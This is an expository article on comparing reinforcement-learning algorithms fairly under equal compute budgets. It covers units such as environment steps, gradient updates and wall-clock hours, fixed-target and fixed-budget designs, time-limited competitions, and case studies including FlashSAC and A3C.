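# Comparing reinforcement-learning algorithms fairly under equal compute budgets

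## Training runs, budgets and units of compute

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trying them out and receiving rewards. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models. Researchers usually argue for a new algorithm by running it and older ones on the same tasks and reporting the scores. These comparisons are hard to interpret unless the algorithms had similar resources, because most learning algorithms score higher when they train for longer or when someone tunes their settings carefully. An algorithm can also score higher because the reported runs happened to be lucky.

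### The parts of an experiment

The agent is the program that makes decisions, and the environment is whatever it acts on, such as a video game, a maze or a simulated robot. At each environment step, the agent observes the current state and takes one action, and the environment returns a new state and a numerical reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a neural network. Many tasks are divided into episodes, which end when the game is over, the robot falls or a time limit runs out.

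The usual score of a policy is its return, the sum of the rewards in an episode. Many algorithms work with a discounted return, which multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, with γ a little below 1. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, use a maze whose only reward is 1 at the goal. With γ = 0.99, an agent that reaches the goal in about 16 steps gets a discounted return of roughly 0.85, and one that takes 1,000 steps gets almost nothing. When discounting is part of the algorithm but not of the problem, Patterson and colleagues advise scoring the policy on the undiscounted return.

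Training changes the weights of the neural network but not the hyperparameters, which the experimenter chooses beforehand. Examples are the learning rate (how far each adjustment moves the weights) and the size of the network. A configuration is one complete assignment of values to all the hyperparameters. A training run is one complete execution of an algorithm with one configuration and one seed, the number that starts the random-number generators. The seed fixes the network's initial weights and the agent's random choices, so two runs that differ only in their seeds can end with quite different policies. Patterson and colleagues liken an algorithm with all its hyperparameters set to a subspecies of laboratory rat, and each run to one animal. A single run is weak evidence about the algorithm with that configuration, just as one rat's time through a maze is weak evidence about its subspecies.

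Algorithms also differ in how they use experience. On-policy learning improves the policy with data the current policy has just collected, then discards that data. Off-policy learning keeps old experience in a replay buffer and learns from it repeatedly. Model-based learning trains a second network to predict how the environment will respond, and uses it to plan or to train on predicted experience. The main on-policy example below is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The off-policy examples are soft actor-critic (SAC), common in robot control, and the deep Q-network (DQN), which surpassed human scores on a range of Atari video games. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) uses TD-MPC2 as its model-based example, alongside PPO and SAC.

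PPO uses a lot of new experience and does little computation on each sample. SAC needs less experience but does more computation on each sample, and a model-based method also uses compute to learn the model and plan with it. A limit on one resource can therefore constrain one algorithm without affecting another.

### What the claim "A is better than B" needs

The claim that algorithm A is better than algorithm B presupposes a set of environments, a score and an amount of training. It also refers either to particular configurations of A and B or to some procedure for finding them. Patterson and colleagues distinguish a fully specified algorithm, with every hyperparameter set, from one that still has some open. PPO as a textbook describes it still has hyperparameters open. Researchers have to choose their values before they can run it, and choosing them well takes additional training runs.

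Algorithms A and B can differ in three budgets. The run budget is what a single training run may consume. The tuning budget is what the experimenter may use to find a configuration, counted either in machine time or in trials, each of which evaluates one configuration. The replication budget is the number of independent runs used to evaluate the chosen configuration. Extra replication makes the estimate of each algorithm's average performance more precise, but it doesn't improve the algorithm. This precision matters because variation between seeds can exceed the difference between the algorithms.

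Patterson and colleagues recommend a two-stage workflow that separates tuning from replication. First, the experimenter runs each candidate configuration several times, picks the best, and checks whether it lies at the edge of the range tested. If it does, the range was too narrow and the search has to be widened. Then the experimenter runs only the chosen configurations again and compares the algorithms on the new results. If the search tries n configurations with k seeds each and the final measurement takes m runs, one algorithm needs n × k + m training runs. Twenty configurations with three seeds each and ten final runs make 70. An algorithm run with its originally published settings needs only the 10 final runs. A table of final results would list ten runs for each algorithm and omit the 60 tuning runs.

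Published comparisons are often unequal in more than one of these budgets, and it matters which algorithm the inequality favours. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested FlashSAC, a fast descendant of SAC, on simulated robots. On tasks with massively parallel simulators, they trained FlashSAC for 50 million steps and PPO for 200 million, which took about three times the compute. They also tuned the older algorithms' hyperparameters for each task, while FlashSAC kept one configuration throughout apart from the discount factor. Both inequalities favour the established methods, so neither can explain FlashSAC's higher scores on the harder tasks. However, the comparison does not count the runs used to find FlashSAC's configuration.

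*RobustRLlib* (2026), a benchmark of algorithms meant to withstand changes in their environment, equalises the number of training seeds but not the budget per run. Each of its twenty main algorithms had five seeds and trained with its own native procedure and prescribed budget. A practical reason to let budgets differ is that some of the twenty learn entirely from recorded data and take no environment steps, so no common number of steps could apply to all of them.

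### Units for the run budget

Episodes are easy to count but vary in length, so agents given the same number of episodes can get very different amounts of experience. Patterson and colleagues imagine a model-based agent that explores a maze for 9,999 steps in its first episode, while a simpler agent happens to reach the goal after 100. By the second episode the model-based agent may already be close to optimal. On a plot against episodes it seems to learn much faster, although it has had about a hundred times the experience. The bias can also run the other way. Good agents have short episodes in a maze, but a walking robot whose episodes end when it falls has longer ones as it improves, and collects more data in each. A budget in episodes also doesn't limit running time, since a poor agent can wander for a very long time before an episode ends.

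Counting environment steps avoids that problem. Steps are the basis of sample efficiency, meaning how good a policy becomes per step, and they are the natural unit when interaction is the main constraint, as with a physical robot. Many simulators repeat each action for several frames, so the frame count is a multiple of the step count, and a comparison must use one or the other throughout. A step count leaves out the computation between steps, which depends on the number of network updates, the network's size and any planning. An experimenter can therefore double that computation without exceeding a step budget.

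In a gradient update, the algorithm takes a batch of experience, computes which direction to move the weights to reduce its error, and moves them a little. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) defines the replay ratio as the number of gradient updates per environment step. The original DQN made one update for every four actions, a ratio of 0.25. The ratio also applies to on-policy algorithms. A PPO run that collects 2,048 steps and passes over them ten times in batches of 64 makes 320 updates, or about 0.16 per step. The same algorithm can run at different ratios. Kim and colleagues used 2 updates per 1,024 steps when FlashSAC had 1,024 simulators running in parallel, and one update per step when it had a single simulator.

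The replay ratio lets an experimenter trade one resource for another. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, fitted curves to SAC and two other off-policy algorithms and found that the number of steps S needed to reach a given return falls as the replay ratio r rises, roughly as

S(r) ≈ S₀ + (b / r)^a,

where S₀ is a minimum that no amount of extra updating can remove, and a and b are constants fitted to the task. More updates per step save steps, with diminishing effect, and cost arithmetic. Raising the ratio carelessly can also make learning worse. Within the range where it helps, though, an algorithm with a high ratio looks good under a step budget partly because that budget does not charge for updates.

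A budget in gradient updates suits learning from recorded data, where there are no environment steps to count. However, it ignores how much new experience an algorithm collects, and it counts an update on a batch of 2,048 the same as an update on a batch of 32. Fedus and colleagues held the number of updates fixed while varying the replay buffer, with settings that ranged from 250 updates per step to one update per 40 steps. Some runs therefore gathered 10,000 times as much experience as others. This design isolated the effects of the buffer, but it would have been very unfair as a comparison between algorithms. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, therefore asks authors to report environment steps, replay ratio, batch size, the number of passes over each batch and whether the algorithm reused old data.

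Floating-point operations, the elementary additions and multiplications a computer performs, put large and small updates on one scale. Rybkin and colleagues estimate the total for their off-policy algorithms as

C ≈ 10 × N × B × r × S,

where N is the number of weights in the network, B the batch size, r the replay ratio and S the number of steps. The usual multiplier for language models is 6; it is higher here because computing the error takes extra passes through the network. With a million weights, batches of 256, one update per step and a million steps, the formula gives about 2.6 × 10^15 operations.

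That figure leaves out the simulator's own work and the order in which the operations have to happen. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (Fu, Rybkin and colleagues, 2025) points out that each extra update must wait for the one before, whereas a larger network mostly adds work that a graphics processor can do in parallel. Quadrupling the replay ratio requires the same number of operations as quadrupling the size of the network, but it is likely to take more wall-clock time.

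Wall-clock time is the time elapsed on stated hardware, including simulation, updates and waiting. It also depends on many factors unrelated to the algorithm. In *COCO*, a platform for benchmarking numerical optimisation, Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) choose not to measure processor time because it depends on the programming language, coding style and machine. They count evaluations of the function being optimised, the closest counterpart to environment steps. Strictly, a wall-clock comparison is between two programs on one computer, and a good algorithm can do worse because it is carelessly implemented.

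A GPU-hour is one graphics processor (GPU) occupied for one hour. GPU-hours track monetary cost better than elapsed time does, since eight GPUs for one hour cost about as much as one GPU for eight hours. Both runs count as eight GPU-hours, so the total doesn't show how long a run took. It also leaves out the GPU model, how busy the GPU was, and the CPUs that often run the simulation. GPU-hours are easy to confuse with elapsed, or wall-clock, time. Bista's table of efficiency measures gives "12 GPU hours" as its example of wall-clock time, which is right only for a run on a single GPU.

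### From steps to hours

A simple model connects most of these units. Let S be the number of environment steps, s the time one simulator needs for a step, P the effective parallelism, U the number of updates and u the time per update. Then the run time is

T = S × s / P + U × u.

Effective parallelism, P, is the actual speed-up from running many copies of the environment at once, which can fall well short of the number of copies. Since U = r × S, the time per step is s / P + r × u. Adding simulators cannot reduce it below r × u. This formula applies when data collection and network updates take turns. If they overlap on separate hardware, the time per step moves towards the larger of the two terms.

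Kim and colleagues estimated run time in much this way. They split it into environment interaction and algorithm updates, counting action selection as part of the updates, and timed everything on identical hardware. They measured interaction time separately for each environment. For updates, they timed each algorithm on one representative task, with a second task for vision, and reused the results for the other tasks, reasoning that the network and training procedure largely determine update time. The resulting estimates are reasonable where the inputs are of similar size.

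The following example and its numbers are invented. Algorithm A is off-policy and makes one update per step with a single simulator. Algorithm B is on-policy, makes one update per hundred steps, and runs enough simulators for an effective parallelism of 20.

| Invented example | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator time per step | 0.6 ms | 0.6 ms |
| Effective parallelism | 1 | 20 |
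| Updates per step | 1 | 0.01 |
| Time per update | 3 ms | 3 ms |
| Total time per step | 3.6 ms | 0.06 ms |
| Time for 1 million steps | 1 hour | 1 minute |
| Return after 1 million steps | 800 | 300 |
| Return after 1 hour | 800 | 900 |

At equal steps, algorithm A scores 800 and B scores 300. At equal hours, B has time for 60 million steps and scores 900 to A's 800. Both results are correct, and Hamed and colleagues found that real rankings can also change depending on whether steps or hours are held equal.

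Giving A the same parallel simulators as B, with their twenty-fold speed-up, would cut A's time per step only from 3.6 to 3.03 milliseconds, because A spends most of its time on updates. A million steps would still take 50 minutes. B's advantage at equal hours depends more on the environment being fast. On a single physical robot that needs 100 milliseconds per step, A would take 103 milliseconds per step and B about 100, so in the time A needs for a million steps, B would manage only 3 per cent more. If the returns per step stayed the same, A would win at both equal steps and equal hours.

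When environment steps and compute both take time or money, an experimenter can also combine them into one budget. Rybkin and colleagues use F = C + δ × S, where C is the compute, S is the number of environment steps, and δ converts one step into the same unit as C, which may be time or money. The run-time model is a case of this with seconds as the unit. The difficulty is that δ is tiny for a fast simulator and large for a robot, so a ranking of algorithms under one value may not hold under another.

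### Fixed budget or fixed target

Whatever the unit of compute, algorithms can be compared in two ways. A fixed-budget design compares the scores they reach after a set amount of compute. A fixed-target design compares how much compute they use to reach a set score. On a learning curve that plots score against compute, the budget is a vertical line and the target is a horizontal one.

Hansen and colleagues prefer the fixed target because ratios of steps or time are usually more meaningful than ratios of score. Suppose that in the invented example A first reaches a return of 700 after 0.7 million steps and B after 20 million. Then A needs about 29 times fewer steps, but it takes 42 minutes and B takes 20. A reader can act on either comparison. After an hour, B scored 900 and A scored 800. This shows which is ahead and by how much, but only someone who knows the task can tell whether the last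 hundred points were easy or very hard to gain.

The fixed budget has the advantage that every run yields a result. *Benchmarking in Optimization* (2020), a guide to good practice, notes that any real computation has a limited budget, so the score at that limit is always well defined. The compute needed to reach a target score may be undefined. If the target is 850, for example, there is no figure to report for A, which stops at 800.

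Leaving out the failures and averaging the successes would reward unreliable algorithms. Hansen and colleagues instead treat a failed run as money spent, and ask what it would cost to keep restarting until one run succeeds. If a fraction p of the runs succeed, the expected cost is

(1 − p) / p × (average cost of a failed run) + (average cost of a successful run).

Suppose one algorithm reaches the target in half its runs, after 400,000 steps on average, and its other runs continue unsuccessfully to a cap of one million steps. If it is restarted after each failure, it needs an average of 1.4 million steps to reach the target. A second algorithm that always needs 900,000 steps is faster by this measure, though it would seem much slower if only successful runs were averaged. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that the cap has a large influence. If every successful run finished within 500,000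 steps, lowering the cap to that number would reduce the first algorithm's average to 900,000 steps, and the two algorithms would tie.

Noise also complicates the use of targets in reinforcement learning, because a policy can pass a target once by luck. Bista defines the time to threshold as the first evaluation at which the score passes a set value, but for safety-critical systems requires the score to stay above that value for several evaluations in a row.

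Throughput, the speed at which a method completes training steps, is sometimes mistaken for one of these two quantities, but it doesn't measure how much the method learns. *GR2PO* (2026), which proposes an algorithm for robot control, reports how long each method took to finish 80 million steps on two simulated walking tasks and 400 million on a humanoid. The new algorithm finished sooner than PPO on two of the three, but PPO improved faster early in training on some tasks. The paper distinguishes the speed of completing a set number of steps from the speed of reaching a given performance.

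Hamed and colleagues observe that papers introducing new algorithms most commonly evaluate them by environment interactions, typically with a fixed budget of interactions. Most of these comparisons therefore show how the algorithms perform at a single number of steps, which the experimenter chooses.

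## Wall-clock limits on training

Under a wall-clock limit, every algorithm trains for the same number of hours and takes as many environment steps as it can. The time between steps counts toward this limit but not toward a limit on environment steps. The ranking can then depend on the computer, the simulator and the quality of the code as well as on the learning method.

### Setting the clock

To impose a time limit fairly, an experimenter has to run all the algorithms on the same type of machine, stop every run at the same point, and decide which activities count towards the limit.

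Researchers can enforce a time limit by shutting the program down at the deadline, or by letting it complete a fixed number of steps while recording the time, then cutting off the learning curve at the deadline. The two methods can give different scores because many programs lower the learning rate gradually over a run, and policies often improve during the last, small adjustments. A program that has the deadline as a setting can finish lowering the rate in time, while a curve cut off at one hour may come from a run whose learning rate was set to fall over ten hours.

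Dizon-Paradis, Wormald and colleagues (2024) specify what counts as training time in *Resource Usage Evaluation of Discrete Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They started the timer after setting up the agent and the environment, and stopped it before saving, testing and evaluating the model. Excluding evaluation makes sense because the experimenter decides how often to test a policy, and frequent tests would otherwise leave less time for training.

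It is harder to decide whether a time limit should include compilation. Some programs first translate their code into a faster form, which takes time at the start but makes every step slightly faster. Two minutes of compilation would be a tenth of a 20-minute run but less than 1 per cent of a four-hour one. Users wait for compilation whether or not it is counted, so excluding it favours compiled programs, especially in short runs.

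Data loading matters most when a program learns from a very large dataset. Its closest counterpart in off-policy reinforcement learning is moving experience into and out of the replay buffer. Kim and colleagues count this as part of environment interaction time, which they treat as the same for every algorithm, although PPO keeps no long-term buffer.

### Why count hours?

Hamed and colleagues argue for measuring time when the aim is to train a policy in simulation and then use it elsewhere, for example on a robot. They reason that when thousands of copies of a simulator run on one graphics processor, another million steps are easy to generate, so an algorithm that needs fewer steps saves its user almost nothing. Elapsed time does matter, in their view, because it determines how soon an engineer can inspect a policy, change the simulator and try again, and when the policy is ready for use.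 On these premises, people in this position should prefer the algorithm that gives them a good policy soonest, however many steps it takes.

The first premise fails for physical robots, and Kim and colleagues argue that it is becoming less true in simulation too, as robot tasks come to involve complicated contact between objects. The second premise is about practitioners. A researcher testing whether a new learning rule is an improvement also has to wait for results, but may learn little about the rule from the waiting time.

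The main objection to wall-clock limits is that a clock also measures the quality of the code and how well the method suits the hardware. FlashSAC illustrates both. Kim and colleagues compiled its code and used lower-precision arithmetic where possible, which alone cut wall-clock time by 5 to 10 per cent, though other algorithms could use the same techniques. They also chose a batch size of 2,048, which nearly saturates the graphics processor.

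A wall-clock limit favours algorithms that suit the hardware. That seems fair to me, because a method that works in parallel is more useful on the computers people have. The limit also favours efficient code, which is harder to justify because someone else can rewrite slow code without changing the algorithm.

### PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2 by steps and by hours

Hamed and colleagues compared PPO, SAC and the model-based TD-MPC2 on 18 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard benchmark in which algorithms learn to balance, swing or move simulated bodies. They trained each algorithm with six seeds on Nvidia A100 graphics processors, then plotted the same runs against both steps and hours.

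SAC and TD-MPC2 generally learned faster per environment step, most clearly on reacher-hard, finger-spin and walker-stand. PPO often reached a high return first when training was measured in hours, most visibly on cheetah-run and finger-spin. On finger-spin, PPO was among the slowest to learn per step but the fastest per hour. It gained this speed by collecting experience from 2,048 copies of the environment at once, not by using experience better.

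Hamed and colleagues also tested robustness. They trained the algorithms with five levels of random variation in physical properties such as mass and friction, from none to extensive, and tested the policies in 15 fixed environments close to the original physics and 15 further from it. All three algorithms could benefit from the variation, and none benefited consistently more than the others, so PPO's popularity for robots probably doesn't come from a special ability to cope with randomised training. More variation was not always better, even when it covered the test conditions.

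The wall-clock result compares PPO running 2,048 simulators with SAC and TD-MPC2 running one each, their standard configuration, so it does not isolate the effect of the algorithm. Hamed and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing parallel versions of SAC and TD-MPC2 next. According to the run-time model in the previous section, extra simulators alone would not be enough. SAC would also have to make far fewer updates per step, and probably change its batch size and network to compensate.

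The two plots also summarise the runs differently. The plot against steps shows the mean of six runs, while the plot against hours shows all six faintly and highlights the best, meaning the run with the highest sum of returns over its learning curve. Highlighting the best run favours an algorithm whose results vary a lot. If returns follow a normal distribution, the best of six runs is on average about 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. If two algorithms had the same mean return but standard deviations of 100 and 20, their best runs would therefore differ by about 100 points on average.

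The time axis shows the length of one run, although finding the best policy took six. Showing the best run is still defensible, since an engineer who trains six policies will use the best one. A reader can better see the effect of changing the axis by comparing the faint curves or asking for the mean on both plots.

Hamed and colleagues estimated the hours by multiplying the number of steps by the average time per step, which they measured over a representative part of training. This stretches or shrinks each learning curve without changing its shape, so it misses any slow start or later change in speed. In a comparison of 2,048 simulators with one, such errors are unlikely to explain a large gap, but they could matter where two curves are close.

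A cleaner example of a reversal comes from outside reinforcement learning. *When Does Muon Actually Win* (2026) compares two optimisers, the rules that turn an error into a change of weights. It runs both on the same five seeds and scores them by the area under the curve of validation loss (the error on data held back from training), at equal data and at equal time. On two language tasks, Muon beat the older AdamW by 3.3 and 4.5 per cent at equal data but lost by 7.0 and 3.4 per cent at equal time. On two image tasks, Muon won on both measures by at least 17 per cent. The difference in final loss at equal time on the larger language task was too small to distinguish from noise.

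### A faster off-policy method

FlashSAC adapts SAC to parallel simulation. It collects experience from 1,024 simulators, makes only two updates per 1,024 steps, and compensates for the few updates with a larger network and larger batches. Its network has 2.5 million weights, compared with the usual 0.2 to 0.5 million for off-policy methods. Because large networks tend to make off-policy learning unstable, Kim and colleagues added several constraints on the size of weights and updates.

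On 15 tasks with simpler robots, FlashSAC did about as well as PPO or slightly better. On 10 tasks with humanoids or many-fingered hands, it reached higher returns in much less time. These results are compatible with those of Hamed and colleagues, whose 18 tasks include no humanoids or robot hands. Together, they suggest that PPO has an advantage per hour over off-policy algorithms as they are usually configured, but not over off-policy learning in general.

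Kim and colleagues calculated training hours by adding simulation and update times, which they measured separately on one computer with an RTX 5090 graphics processor. This method uses the same simulator speed for every algorithm, so an interruption during one run can't distort the ranking. It also lets experimenters convert learning curves from other laboratories into hours on a single machine, which helped Kim and colleagues because they reused published results where they could. However, the sum doesn't account for the time a program saves by simulating and updating at the same time, or for delays when both tasks need the same processor.

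On a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, a FlashSAC policy walked stably on flat ground after about 20 minutes of training in simulation, while PPO needed about three hours. Learning to climb stairs took about four hours with FlashSAC and nearly 20 with PPO. These times compare two complete training recipes, not just the algorithms, because the reward weights also differed. The paper's main text describes the rewards as identical, but the appendix lists several differences, including a penalty of 200 for ending an episode early that applies only to PPO. Kim and colleagues explain that each method needed its own weights to work on the real robot.

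FlashSAC's default settings are not always the fastest. *FlashRFCL* (Choi, Tao and Christensen, 2026) used FlashSAC to learn robot tasks from a single demonstration, with a reward only for success. The training time needed to reach an 80 per cent success rate fell as the number of simulators rose to about 1,024, then increased because simulation on the graphics processor no longer sped up in proportion. Too few updates per simulation step (a low replay ratio) also slowed learning, and *FlashRFCL* used eight per 1,024 steps where Kim and colleagues used two. The number of simulators and the replay ratio are therefore hyperparameters whose best values depend on the task and the computer. A comparison by hours that leaves them at their defaults can greatly underestimate what an algorithm can achieve in that time.

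### What a deadline selects

A time limit affects both how far each run gets and which configurations look good. The clearest measurement of this comes from physics prediction, not reinforcement learning. The Well is a 15-terabyte collection of physical simulations for training neural networks to predict how quantities such as pressure or density will change. The Well reports example results from runs limited to 12 hours, with little or no tuning, and later papers treated those results as serious baselines.

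Pincha, Dimnaku and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset*, kept the 12-hour limit but tuned one type of network separately for each of 17 tasks, trying tens of configurations per task. They beat the published results for that network and a closely related one on 15 tasks, although their networks received only the latest state of each simulation as input and the published ones received up to four. Giving every network the same training time had evidently not made the published results a fair measure of what these networks could do.

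Of the 17 selected runs, 7 were still improving when the 12 hours ran out. The other 10 had stopped because their error was no longer falling, but Pincha and colleagues warn against treating even these as finished. They had chosen the learning-rate schedules and stopping rules under the same 12-hour limit, and a longer limit might have favoured different ones. The number of passes over the data also differed widely between runs, with one making 4 and another 596.

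Pincha and colleagues then raised the limit to 36 hours on one dataset, which simulates sound waves in a maze, and repeated the search.

| Sound waves in a maze | 12-hour limit | 36-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier modes (fineness of detail) | 64 | 128 |
| Width of the network | 32 | 48 |
| Rank (1 means no compression) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Batch size | 32 | 8 |
| Learning rate | 0.002 | 0.0008 |
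| Passes over the data | 17 | 38 |
| Prediction error | 0.0229 | 0.0049 |

When the time limit rose from 12 to 36 hours, the error fell by a factor of 4.7, and the winning configuration changed to a larger network with a lower learning rate. The new configuration took about 57 minutes per pass, compared with 42 for the earlier winner, so it would have completed only about 12 passes in 12 hours. A short deadline puts such a configuration at a disadvantage because each pass takes longer and the lower learning rate makes less immediate progress. The experiment can't separate the effect of extra training from that of the new configuration, and each result comes from a single seed. The 36-hour run was also still improving when it ended.

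The published error on this dataset was 0.506. Tuning under the 12-hour limit reduced it 22-fold, a much larger gain than tripling the time later produced.

Time limits also favor faster algorithms in reinforcement learning. In the 2020 Procgen competition, which required agents to learn a range of simple video games, entrants had two hours of training per game. Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues (2021) collected the entrants' accounts of what worked in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*. Recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step, were too slow. Extra learning objectives may have failed because they left time for too few training steps. One entrant's algorithm alternated between on-policy and off-policy learning. It took too long, so he removed the on-policy phase and spread data collection over many parallel actors, which made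 it a substantially different algorithm. His entry came second for sample efficiency.

### Limits on both steps and hours

Like Procgen, the MineRL competitions of 2019 and 2020 limited both time and environment steps. Entrants wrote programs that learned, partly from recordings of human players, to find a diamond in the video game Minecraft. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) reports the 2019 limits, and *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (Guss, Milani and colleagues, 2021) reports those for 2020.

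| Competition | Machine | Time limit | Step limit | Steps per second to reach both limits together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineRL 2019 | Azure NC6 or NC12 | 144 hours | 8 million | 15 |
| MineRL 2020 | One Nvidia P100 | 96 hours | 8 million | 23 |
| Procgen 2020 | One Nvidia V100 | 2 hours | 8 million | 1,100 |

The last column is the step limit divided by the time limit. A program that runs faster than this rate reaches the step limit first, and a slower one reaches the time limit first, so entrants under the same rules can hit different limits. In MineRL 2019, the second-place team learned entirely from the human recordings and took no environment steps, so only the time limit could affect it.

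*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced the Procgen games, reports that PPO takes about 3 GPU-hours for 25 million steps at the easy setting. At that speed, 8 million steps would take just under an hour. If the competition's machines were similar, an algorithm could take about twice as long per step as PPO and still finish. A slower one would run out of time before completing all 8 million steps.

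The organisers, Guss and colleagues, limited the number of steps to encourage sample-efficient methods. They limited hardware and time so that people without large computers could compete and reproduce the results, and chose one P100 GPU for four days as an upper bound on consumer hardware.

To enforce the limits, the MineRL organisers retrained the finalists' programs from scratch. In 2019 they counted skipped frames against the step limit and deleted any file larger than 4 megabytes, in case it contained an already trained network. They found limits on time and steps easy to enforce, unlike the rule against building in knowledge of the game, which a committee had to check by reading code. But because the rules specified both the machine and the number of days, they could not move a slow entry to faster hardware, and the results came late.

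These rules equalised the budget for each run but left tuning largely unrestricted. Almost all the Procgen finalists tuned their hyperparameters, and one team came second for generalisation using ordinary PPO after extensive hyperparameter searches on rented computers. The final Procgen score was also the best of three trials, which favours algorithms with variable results, just as highlighting the best run on a plot does.

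### Timing runs to a target

AlgoPerf, a benchmark for methods of training neural networks, fixes the target score instead of the training time. Its tasks, or workloads, include image recognition but not reinforcement learning. For each workload, the organisers set a score on validation data in advance and measure how long each method takes to reach it on standard hardware. A run that doesn't reach the score within a maximum time counts as a failure.

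The rules also specify whether tuning counts toward the time limit. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), which set out the original rules, distinguishes two tracks. In external tuning, entrants supply ranges for their hyperparameters, the organisers try a modest, fixed number of configurations, and only the fastest for each workload counts. Trying k configurations can use up to k times as much machine time as any single run. In self-tuning, the program must do any tuning within the timed run. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026), which describes the current rules, gives self-tuning entrants one and a half times the external-tuning time on each of nine workloads.

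Self-tuning has proved much harder than external tuning. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) reports that in the first competition, five entries beat the baseline with external tuning. In the self-tuning track, only the winner, Schedule-Free AdamW, was competitive with the baseline, and the rest scored far below it. Distributed Shampoo won the external-tuning track even though it does more computation per update than the usual optimisers, so heavier updates can save more time than they add.

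### Repeating a time-limited run

Repeating a run with the same code, configuration, seed and number of steps should give a similar result, apart from small differences in arithmetic. Under a time limit, a faster computer takes more steps and so produces a different policy. Even machines of the same type can run at different speeds if another program is using one of them. *Purifying Shampoo* (2025), a study of the Shampoo optimiser on AlgoPerf workloads, notes that a problem with either the benchmark's code or the hardware seems to have affected one of its own times.

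A new computer rarely speeds up all algorithms equally. In the previous section's invented example, algorithm A spent 0.6 milliseconds per step on simulation and 3 milliseconds on updates, while B spent 0.03 milliseconds on each.

| Steps in one hour (invented example) | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
| Original computer | 1.0 million | 60 million |
| Updates twice as fast | 1.7 million | 80 million |
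| Simulation twice as fast | 1.1 million | 80 million |

Doubling the speed of updates lets A take 71 per cent more steps in the same time, and B 33 per cent more. Doubling the speed of simulation lets A take only 9 per cent more steps, and B 33 per cent more again. On the original computer, B scored 900 after an hour and A scored 800. If A was still improving, faster updates might put it ahead, but faster simulation would probably leave B in front.

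Hardware in real studies differs by at least this much. Hamed and colleagues used A100s, Choi and colleagues used the much older RTX 2080 Ti, and Kim and colleagues used an RTX 5090 for their benchmarks but an A100 for training the humanoid. The amount of computation done in an hour therefore differs between these papers.

The simplest remedy is to record how many steps and updates each run completed within the time limit. Another laboratory can then train for the same number of steps on hardware of any speed and check the timing separately. Plotting scores against both steps and hours, with the same summary statistic in each plot, shows whether the algorithms' ranking depends on the choice of axis.

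Authors should also report the hardware, the number of parallel simulators and the throughput. Separate times for simulation and updates are more useful than a single figure for steps per second, because a reader can replace either time with a measurement from another machine. It helps to continue some runs past the time limit, because a faster computer would get further along the learning curve in the same time, and runs stopped at the limit have no data for that part of the curve.

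Pincha and colleagues recommend reporting why each time-limited run stopped and, preferably, how its validation score changed during training. They also recommend including the time limit in the claim itself, so that a paper reports the error "after at most 12 hours" under a stated search procedure rather than just the performance of a type of network.

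## Equal budgets across different ways of training

Some pairs of algorithms train so differently that any measure of compute favours one of them. Anyone comparing such a pair has to choose which resource to hold equal, and that choice can determine which algorithm wins.

### Serial and parallel training

A serial algorithm acts in one environment and learns as it goes. A parallel algorithm runs many copies of the environment at once, so it may use hundreds of times as many processors in the same number of hours. Core-hours (processor cores multiplied by hours) account for the extra hardware but, like GPU-hours, don't show how long a run took.

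The asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C) is an early example of the problem. In this on-policy algorithm, several copies of the agent, each with its own environment, update one shared network without waiting for each other. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) compared A3C, trained on 16 CPU cores, with DQN and its descendants on 57 Atari games. Scores are percentages of a human player's score.

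| Algorithm | Training | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 8 days, GPU | 122 | 48 |
| Prioritised DQN | 8 days, GPU | 464 | 128 |
| Gorila (parallel DQN) | 4 days, 100 machines | 215 | 71 |
| A3C | 1 day, 16 cores | 344 | 68 |
| A3C | 4 days, 16 cores | 497 | 117 |
| A3C with memory | 4 days, 16 cores | 623 | 113 |

Mnih and colleagues' conclusion that A3C beat the best earlier method in half the time holds for the mean score but not for the median, which was higher for prioritised DQN. A few games with enormous scores can dominate the mean.

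It is also unclear which side used more compute. Four days on 16 cores is 1,536 core-hours and eight days on a GPU is 192 GPU-hours, but there is no natural way to convert between the two. Running both algorithms on a GPU would not have solved this problem. As *Reinforcement Learning through Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic on a GPU* (2016) explains, A3C learns from small batches of fresh data, so a GPU would be idle most of the time. A simple GPU version was no faster than the CPU version.

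Tuning was also unequal in one of the comparisons. Mnih and colleagues plotted learning speed on five games by averaging the best 5 of 50 runs for each asynchronous method, with a random learning rate in each run. The DQN curve averages five seeds with fixed hyperparameters. Keeping only the best tenth makes the asynchronous methods look faster than they are in a typical run.

"Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning" measured the benefit of parallelism by timing each method to a fixed score. With 16 threads, A3C reached that score 12.5 times as fast as with one, so it used 28 per cent more core-hours (16 / 12.5 = 1.28). One-step Q-learning, a simpler method, reached it 24.1 times as fast and so used a third fewer core-hours. It needed less data when many agents explored at once, so parallelism improved both how well it learned and how quickly the program ran.

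Evolution strategies take parallelism further. Each worker adds random noise to the network's weights, plays an episode and sends the others its return, which is a single number. The others have its random seed, so they can reconstruct the noise without being sent it. All the workers then move the weights towards the noise that scored well. Salimans, Ho and colleagues used 1,440 workers to teach a simulated humanoid to walk in under ten minutes, which would have taken one worker up to ten days (*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, 2017).

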